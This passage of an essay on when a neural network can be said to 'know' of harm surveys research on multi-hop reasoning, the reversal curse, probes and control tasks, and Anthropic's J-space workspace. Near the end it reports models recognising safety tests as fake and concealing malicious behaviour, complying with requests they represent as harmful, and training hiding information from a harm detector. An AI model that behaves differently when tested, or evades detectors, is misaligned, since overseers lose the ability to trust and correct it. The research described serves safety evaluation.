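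Putting both facts in the prompt avoids lookups in the weights, but relatively small models still struggle to combine them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested this with about the simplest question possible. Three sentences gave people's birth years, three more said who was born in the same year as whom, and the last asked for a birth year that the model had to find through one of these links. Transformers with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50%, compared with 33.3% for guessing among the three years. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text, much less than a clinic's notes contain, removed most of that advantage. Smaller models and other designs did no better than guessing. Llama 3 8B is the same size as the largest models tested here but did better with facts in the prompt in the other experiment, possibly because it had far more training.

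### What a right answer shows

Larger models often answer two-hop questions about the real world correctly, but this is weak evidence that they combine facts. If a model is asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, her name and the United States may have appeared together many times in its training data. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore left out questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in training.

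Researchers also disagree about whether making models larger solves the problem. Wang and colleagues, summarising earlier studies, wrote that larger models fail to combine facts they have stored roughly as often as smaller ones do. Balesni and colleagues found that all the newer models they compared did better with written steps, but that the gap might be closing as models grow. They warn that the larger models could have memorised more of the answers. Most of these tests used models from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may understate what the strongest models can now do, and the differences between conditions are probably a better guide.

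### Facts that work in one direction

A network can even fail to reverse a single fact. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on statements about fictional celebrities, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each group had only 30 facts, but the training data included each fact in 30 wordings. The model answered correctly 96.7% of the time when the question followed the order of the training text and asked who composed the piece. When the question started from Hawthorne's name, accuracy fell to 0.1%. In the group that put the name first, the model given the description assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name.

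GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This comparison is less controlled, because OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing personal information and has not disclosed its training data. But Llama models without that privacy training had the same weakness.

If every pharmacology text says "patients on X must never take Y", a network might recall the warning when asked about X but miss it when asked about Y. The network would then be like Elga and Rayo's telephone directory. This one-way recall is a strong objection to the sum guarantee, under which a network that knows that A is B automatically knows that B is A.

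The failure depends on training, though. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models did much better on reversed questions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored zero. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. Berglund and colleagues also found that models had no trouble reversing a statement when it was in the prompt.

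### Conclusions that a network reaches during training

The networks discussed so far have looked worse at combining facts than a careful clerk, but *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes one that combined them in a way few clerks could. Researchers trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of short documents, each giving the distance or direction between a known city and a place called "City 50337". One document might give its distance from Sydney as 16,900 km. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away and added noise to the distances. No single document identified City 50337 as Paris, but the model inferred it from the documents together.

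Afterwards the model could often name the country City 50337 was in, or a food people commonly eat there, without writing out any steps or seeing the distances again. Ten versions of the model, trained with different code names, consistently beat a baseline that accounted for guessing. In other tasks, models worked out from individual coin flips whether a coin was biased, and defined a mathematical function after seeing only examples of its inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, which never learned some of the functions, but performance was still unreliable.

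A model can identify Paris from thousands of scattered clues but cannot work out where Russ's wife was born from two plain statements. One likely reason is that the clues were all about the same unknown city. The model had about 5,000 documents on each hidden city, and it could better predict all the distances in them if its internal pattern for "City 50337" came to resemble its pattern for Paris. Training therefore rewarded the model for reaching the right conclusion, whereas training on the two separate documents about Russ and Hay did not reward it for connecting Russ with Showing.

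The timing also differs, because GPT-3.5 had probably identified the city during training rather than when someone asked. The researchers also put up to 200 of the documents in the prompt and asked the same questions, again without written steps, and the model did much worse. Once it had identified the city, answering a question about the food there meant combining one newly learned fact with one old one, as with a question about the creator of someone's favourite programming language.

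*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) discusses related findings. Models have described a behaviour that researchers trained into them without naming it, and have learned more from sources that proved reliable in training than from unreliable ones.

These results make it risky for a developer to rely on removing dangerous facts from the training data. Even if the developer removed every sentence stating that taking X with Y is fatal, the network might still learn this from thousands of case reports of patients who took both. The network would then hold the conclusion itself, and the developer could not defend it by arguing that it held only the separate, innocent facts.

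### A circuit from Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, reached a correct two-hop answer. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin".

Single units are hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a substitute model that approximately reproduces the original model's computations with 30 million features, many of which have a clear meaning. They then drew a graph of which features influenced which others on this prompt. The features for Dallas activated features for Texas, although the word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Separately, the word "capital" activated features that push the model to name a capital. The Texas features and these capital features together activated features that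 push the model towards "Austin".

The graph describes the substitute, so the researchers checked the graph against the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. In the most convincing test, they turned down the Texas features and turned up the California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". It must therefore have been using the state to find the capital.

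Besides the route through Texas, the graph showed a more direct one from Dallas to Austin, presumably because the two cities often appear together in text. Combining facts and using a shortcut can therefore both contribute to the same answer, and a researcher who found only one of them would misjudge how the model would handle a less familiar city.

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures a small part of what the model does. They chose to publish cases that worked. The Dallas circuit is good evidence that a production model can combine facts in one pass, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues also report a case in which the model began to answer a harmful request before it had combined the parts of the request.

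### What written reasoning changes

When a model writes out its steps, the bridge becomes a token that every layer can use in producing the next one. This is like a memo that reaches the pharmacist too late for one decision but in time for the next. In the invented chains about Russ and Hay, writing out the steps was enough to take models from chance to good accuracy, with no change to their weights or stored facts. It also lets a model do more lookups in a row than its number of layers would otherwise allow.

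Writing out reasoning steps does not always help. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro a hard comparison puzzle with thousands of facts in the prompt, where guessing would score 33.3%. Gemini scored 28.7% when it answered directly and 11.3% when it wrote out its reasoning, mostly because it concluded that the answer could not be decided. A small transformer that had trained on the facts for long enough scored 99.3%. Both commercial models are old, but the puzzle shows that writing helps only if the model finds the right facts to write down. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) examined the errors six models made when reasoning in writing across several documents. An automated judge agreed with human reviewers on only 50% to 75% of the error labels, so it can be hard to tell where the written reasoning went wrong.

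The clinic's model must also combine facts that the question doesn't identify, which almost none of these experiments test. "Where was Russ's spouse born?" identifies the facts to combine. A doctor who asks what to prescribe does not mention interactions, so the model has to check for them unprompted. A model could score 100% on two-hop questions and still recommend Y because the doctor's question didn't prompt that check.

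The experiments suggest that the clinic is safest when the notes name X and the model has often had to use X's interactions to choose a drug, because it will then probably make the connection in a single pass. It is less likely to do so if the notes give only a brand name, and least likely if it learned both the brand's ingredient and the interaction recently, from separate documents, and never practised using either. Asking it to list the patient's drugs and check each one against Y before it recommends anything would help in all of these cases and take a few seconds.

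Such a list would also help settle what the model knew. If it wrote that the patient takes X and that X with Y is fatal, then recommended Y anyway, it would be hard to argue under any of the three views that it did not know. A list without the warning would be less conclusive, because the model may have connected the facts internally without writing them down. Balesni and colleagues note that the steps a model writes do not always reflect how it reached its answer.

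## Whether finding harm in a network's internals shows that the network knows it

Since a model's written steps may not reflect how it reached its answer, an investigator may prefer to examine its activations. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a given fact from those activations. But if a probe detects danger from the activations of the clinic's model, some of the inference may have happened in the probe and not in the model, just as a prosecutor may assemble a file that no employee ever saw.

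### How a probe can do the adding up

To train a probe, researchers run many texts through the network and label each one, for instance by whether the patient takes X. They record the activations at one layer and fit the probe to predict the labels from them, without changing the network. Then they test the probe on new texts. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and predicts yes if the total is above a threshold.

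Suppose an investigator labels thousands of patients' notes by whether drug Y would kill the patient. Y kills everyone who takes drug X and no one else, so her labels only record who takes X. A probe trained on these labels will learn to detect X, and it could be perfectly accurate on a network that was never trained on any pharmacology, because the pharmacology came from the investigator's labels.

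A better experiment would vary both facts. Suppose each prompt also contains an invented drug bulletin that describes the combination as fatal in half of the prompts and safe in the rest. Let p be 1 if the patient takes X and 0 if he doesn't, and let q be 1 if the combination is fatal and 0 if it is safe. If the network represents p and q in separate directions, a linear probe can calculate p + q − 1.5, which is above zero only when the patient takes X and the combination is fatal.

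| p | q | p + q − 1.5 | Both true? | Exactly one true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | No | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | No | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | No | No |

This probe would identify every patient in danger, even if the network had never connected the two facts.

A linear probe cannot do the same for "exactly one is true", the condition that made Y deadly when some batches contained an additive. Any linear probe that reads only p and q gives a score s(p, q) = ap + bq + c. To be right every time, it needs s(1, 0) and s(0, 1) to be above zero and s(1, 1) and s(0, 0) to be below it. But whatever a, b and c are,

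s(1, 0) + s(0, 1) = a + b + 2c = s(1, 1) + s(0, 0).

The left side would have to be positive and the right side negative, so no such probe exists. If the four cases are equally common, a linear probe that has only separate representations of p and q can classify at most 75% of cases correctly. A linear probe that does much better must be using something that already depends on both facts together. The test works only for linear probes, because a probe with layers of its own could compute "exactly one" from p and q itself.

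### Combinations that a network has no use for

One researcher concluded from experiments on Llama 2 13B that language models do compute such combinations without a reason, an idea he had thought absurd and had set out to disprove. He took true and false statements about which countries cities are in, half of them containing "not", and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. Linear probes could detect, with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" appeared, though the model had no obvious reason to track this.

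He considered several explanations. The probe's success on the combination seems to depend on something the model learned, rather than on some direction in a network with thousands of dimensions matching it by chance. When he shuffled the model's weights, probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" separately but could no longer beat 75% on the combination. Early layers might compute many combinations indiscriminately in case later layers use them. The model might also track which features are basic and make those more prominent than their combinations. He leaned towards a more mundane explanation, that the model computes many useful features which each correlate slightly with the combination, and the probe adds them up.

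Another researcher suggested that the two facts might interfere with each other. If some of the same attention heads carry both facts, the model will represent each one slightly differently when the other is present, and a probe can detect the difference. In that case, the facts have affected each other's representations without the network drawing any conclusion from them.

The finding may not hold everywhere. In a similar test on a different model, using product reviews, the reported early results were at most 75% on the combination. But if the finding holds widely, it is a problem for the single-knower guarantee. A network with 10,000 features has about 50 million pairs of features. If a probe can find a direction for most of these combinations, and the guarantee counts every such direction as something the network represents, the network will count as knowing a vast number of things it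 never uses. That would bring the guarantee closer to the sum guarantee, which it was supposed to improve on.

### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by memorising its training examples. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out that if activations preserve everything in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. They proposed checking each probe on a control task with random answers.

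Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that it kept wherever it appeared. ELMo's training contained no information about these labels, so a probe could learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

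| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task and could memorise almost everything, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on networks' internals for AI safety, treats low selectivity as leaving open whether the network has the information.

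Random labels are not always a fair comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same label in a control task, which may reduce the control to trivial memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. That small gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels reflects only the power of the probe and not the network.

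Researchers now often design controls to test for a specific shortcut they suspect a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a chain of reasoning will recover the right answer when patched in. Early states in the chain work more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average margin was 0.284 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

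Control tasks would not catch the probe that calculates p + q − 1.5. It has only three numbers to learn and could not memorise random labels for thousands of patients, so it would appear highly selective even though the probe itself does the addition. Control tasks detect memorisation, but this probe's fault is the same as that of the prosecutor, who does the company's reasoning for it.

### Tests for belief

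Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for when it makes sense to call a representation a belief. A representation can meet them to a greater or lesser degree. The clinic examples in the table are invented.

| Requirement | Meaning | What an investigator would look for at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | What researchers decode is mostly true, on questions the model should get right | The reading is "dangerous" for well-known fatal combinations |
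| Coherence | It stays consistent when they negate, rephrase or combine sentences | "Y is safe for him" and "Y is not safe for him" get opposite readings |
| Uniformity | One way of decoding works across different subjects | The same direction marks danger from drugs and from faulty wiring |
| Use | The model uses the representation to decide what to output | Changing the reading changes the prescription or the warning |

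A probe's accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether it detects what a model takes to be true, because other properties coincide with truth. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that seemed to detect this, but their statements contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when they trained the probes on other negated sentences.

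Requiring coherence would have exposed that failure, but coherence is not enough either. A direction that tracked what most Westerners believe could be coherent without tracking what the model takes to be true. A probe that worked uniformly across subjects would be much more useful, because researchers could trust it where they don't know the answer. The evidence for such uniformity is mixed. Another team had found that the direction for truth seemed to differ even between plain and negated statements about cities.

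Of the requirements, use bears most directly on a guarantee about knowing harm, and reading activations without changing them cannot establish it. A direction may match the danger perfectly even though no later layer uses it, just as Llama 2 presumably made no use of the combination of "Alice" and "not". In a causal intervention, researchers change the activation only along that direction and see what the model does. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation.

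If researchers edit a model's internal representation of "people" from plural to singular, they know the model should continue with "is" instead of "are". The effect of editing a belief also depends on what the model is trying to do. A model trying to save a patient and a model trying to kill him would both rely on the fact that drug Y is fatal. If researchers reversed that belief, the first model would become more likely to prescribe Y and the second less likely. An investigator should count either change as evidence that the model uses the belief.

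If nothing changes, the model may never have used the representation, or it may be indifferent to the patient. The investigator should therefore try the same change in other tasks, such as writing a warning for the nurse. If the warning disappears, indifference becomes much more plausible.

### Recognising harm and complying anyway

A model trained to refuse harmful requests might represent only "I should refuse this", with no separate representation of harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested this on three chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights: Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They looked at activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that end the user's turn.

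Researchers averaged a model's activations for harmful requests that it refused and, separately, for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which average the activations resembled when the model made a mistake. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model had accepted mostly resembled other harmful requests, and harmless ones that it had refused, such as a question about how to "strangle" financial options, mostly resembled other harmless requests. At the end of the full prompt, which continues past the request, they instead resembled requests that had received the same response.

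The researchers found a direction for harmfulness and another for refusal by subtracting one average from the other. Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations for harmless requests made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of them, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective on the other two models. To tell the directions apart, the researchers asked the models to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether a request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". If both directions had encoded only reluctance to answer, they should have had the same effect.

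This is decent evidence of use, and it means a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. A model that does this looks more like the nurse who has seen both facts but has a long queue than like the clinic whose staff never connected them. Zhao and colleagues trained models on up to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The models began to accept other harmful requests, but their internal harmfulness scores barely changed.

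Models do not always recognise the harm in the harmful requests they accept, though. When the researchers used the harmfulness score as a detector, it flagged 93.9% of the harmful requests that Llama 2 had accepted, but only 59.3% of those that Llama 3 had accepted and 54.6% for Qwen2. In many of the remaining cases, the model may have failed to recognise the harm. The directions for harmfulness also varied more across kinds of harm than the directions for refusal did, which counts against a uniform representation of harm. The detector could therefore fail on unfamiliar kinds of request. Zhao and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof and warn that larger models may behave differently.

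The clinic is a harder case because nothing about the doctor's request sounds harmful, whereas Zhao and colleagues studied requests whose wording or purpose made the harm fairly plain. A model could represent malicious requests very well without representing what Y would do to this patient.

### Facts that a model holds but does not state

An investigator could ask the model whether X with Y is fatal, but a wrong answer would not prove that it lacked the fact. *Inside-Out* (2025) defines a model as having hidden knowledge when some function of its internals ranks possible answers more accurately than any function of its outputs. Across three language models, scoring answers from the internals revealed more knowledge than every external method the researchers tried. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to a score of 0.7 rather than 0.5.

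The definition requires only that such a function exist, so a model can meet it without ever applying the function. A company with a decisive letter in its archive would pass a similar test, whether or not anyone there had read it. The result is good evidence that models store more pieces of information than they report, but weaker evidence that they have drawn conclusions from those pieces. Even so, the result makes it risky for a developer to plead ignorance on the grounds that the model gave the wrong answer in testing.

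*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) links some unstated information more closely to behaviour. The researchers found words represented inside Anthropic's Claude models that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude read search results containing planted instructions, its activations represented them as suspicious. During some safety tests, the researchers found "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised it was being tested. Removing these representations could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had otherwise concealed. The recognition therefore affected the model's behaviour, even though the model had not mentioned it.

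### A workspace inside the network

Gurnee and colleagues took their framework from global workspace theory, an account of consciousness in the brain. In this theory, many specialised processes run separately, and information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a workspace they can all read. The researchers looked for something in Claude that does the same job, and took no position on whether Claude has experiences.

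Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from a small change to the residual stream at one layer. They calculate how such a change would affect the stream at the final layer, for the same token and every later one, and average the effect over a thousand prompts. The result is a matrix J for each layer. For an activation h, the lens gives every token in the vocabulary a score,

softmax(W · norm(Jh)),

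where W is the model's own last step, which turns the final stream into scores for tokens, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top words are those that the activation tends to make the model say across many contexts, whether or not it will say them in this one. The researchers use the name J-space for the part of the stream that consists of a few of these word directions at a time, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in a layer's activations.

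To find out what this small part does, they swapped one word's direction for another's and left the rest of the activation alone.

| What the model had to do | Swap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs | Spider for ant | The answer changed from 8 to 6 |
| Name an author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage | Spanish for French | García Márquez became Victor Hugo |
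| Continue the Spanish passage | Spanish for French | It continued in Spanish |
| Report the length of a line of text | Numbers in the forties for the sixties | The answer changed from 46 to 65 |
| Continue the text with lines of the same length | Numbers in the forties for the sixties | It broke the line in the same place |

On 50 questions that required an unspoken middle step, such as "spider", replacing that step with another produced the answer that matched the replacement 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The same replacement could also change answers to different questions. For example, replacing France with China changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent. Over 192 trials of this kind, the swap worked 76 times at normal strength and 101 times at double strength. It failed mostly where the original word was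 only weakly present.

An ordinary probe could be very accurate while mostly reading activity that has little effect on the network's answer. In one experiment, researchers built a probe for each unspoken middle step without using the lens, then split it into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The part inside usually made up only 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers also kept the J-space fixed.

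Anthropic also reports that when researchers stopped Claude from using the J-space, it still interacted normally but lost its higher-order cognitive functions. Most of what the model does seems to bypass this workspace. It needs the workspace mainly to report information or to use that information for something unfamiliar.

### Whether split facts become the network's knowledge there

The single-knower guarantee badly needed a reason to choose a particular component, and the J-space provides one. The model can report the information in this workspace and use it in many different tasks, which is much of what people expect from a person who knows something. The J-space is also the closest thing researchers have found to the awareness that the *Model Penal Code* requires, if awareness means access to information and not experience.

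An investigator could read the J-space just before the clinic's model recommended Y. If she found "fatal" there, and swapping it for "harmless" made the model's warning to the nurse no longer mention the danger, she would have good grounds for saying that the network knew of the harm. Finding only X and "interaction" would leave open whether the model had connected them.

Finding no sign of harm in the J-space would prove little about whether the network knows of it, because a model can act on information that never enters the J-space. Claude, for example, broke lines at about the right length without any number appearing there. The basic lens also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and a drug's name often takes several. The researchers describe extensions for longer phrases but call the lens approximate and incomplete. A word can also be present without affecting the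 task, as "Spanish" was when the model continued the Spanish passage. Whatever the lens finds, it can't settle whether the network knows of the harm without an intervention.

The comparison with the brain is also loose. A transformer has no obvious equivalent of the brain's separate input processors, and its workspace operates within one pass through the layers instead of through loops. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, explain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the work kept changing during their discussions with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, partly in response to their questions. Such scrutiny is useful but is not an independent replication. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on Claude because Anthropic does not release the model's weights, but they can apply the lens to open models.

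A guarantee that covered only what appears in the workspace would not be justified even if the workspace could be read perfectly. The line-breaking model used its count competently without "knowing" it in this sense, and a model might respond to a patient's weakness just as skilfully and automatically. To cover such cases, a developer would need the organisation guarantee, which is not limited to the workspace.

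### Training against the detector

If a developer trains a model until a detector for knowing harm stops finding any, the model may learn to carry the same information in a form the detector misses, while the harmful behaviour continues.

A company has a similar incentive when the law makes it liable only for what some employee knows, and the manager who stopped the receptionist's forms was responding to that incentive. The developer's case is different because the concealment can happen without anyone intending it. But a developer who noticed that the readings had improved while the prescriptions had not, and continued anyway, would be in much the same position as the manager.

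Training can also change the workspace for the better. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space, and removing them largely undid the improvement. This result suggests a risk for anyone relying on the lens as evidence, because training a model to deny harm when asked might also change what the lens finds. A developer should therefore keep at least one detector out of training and check that detector's readings against what the model prescribes.
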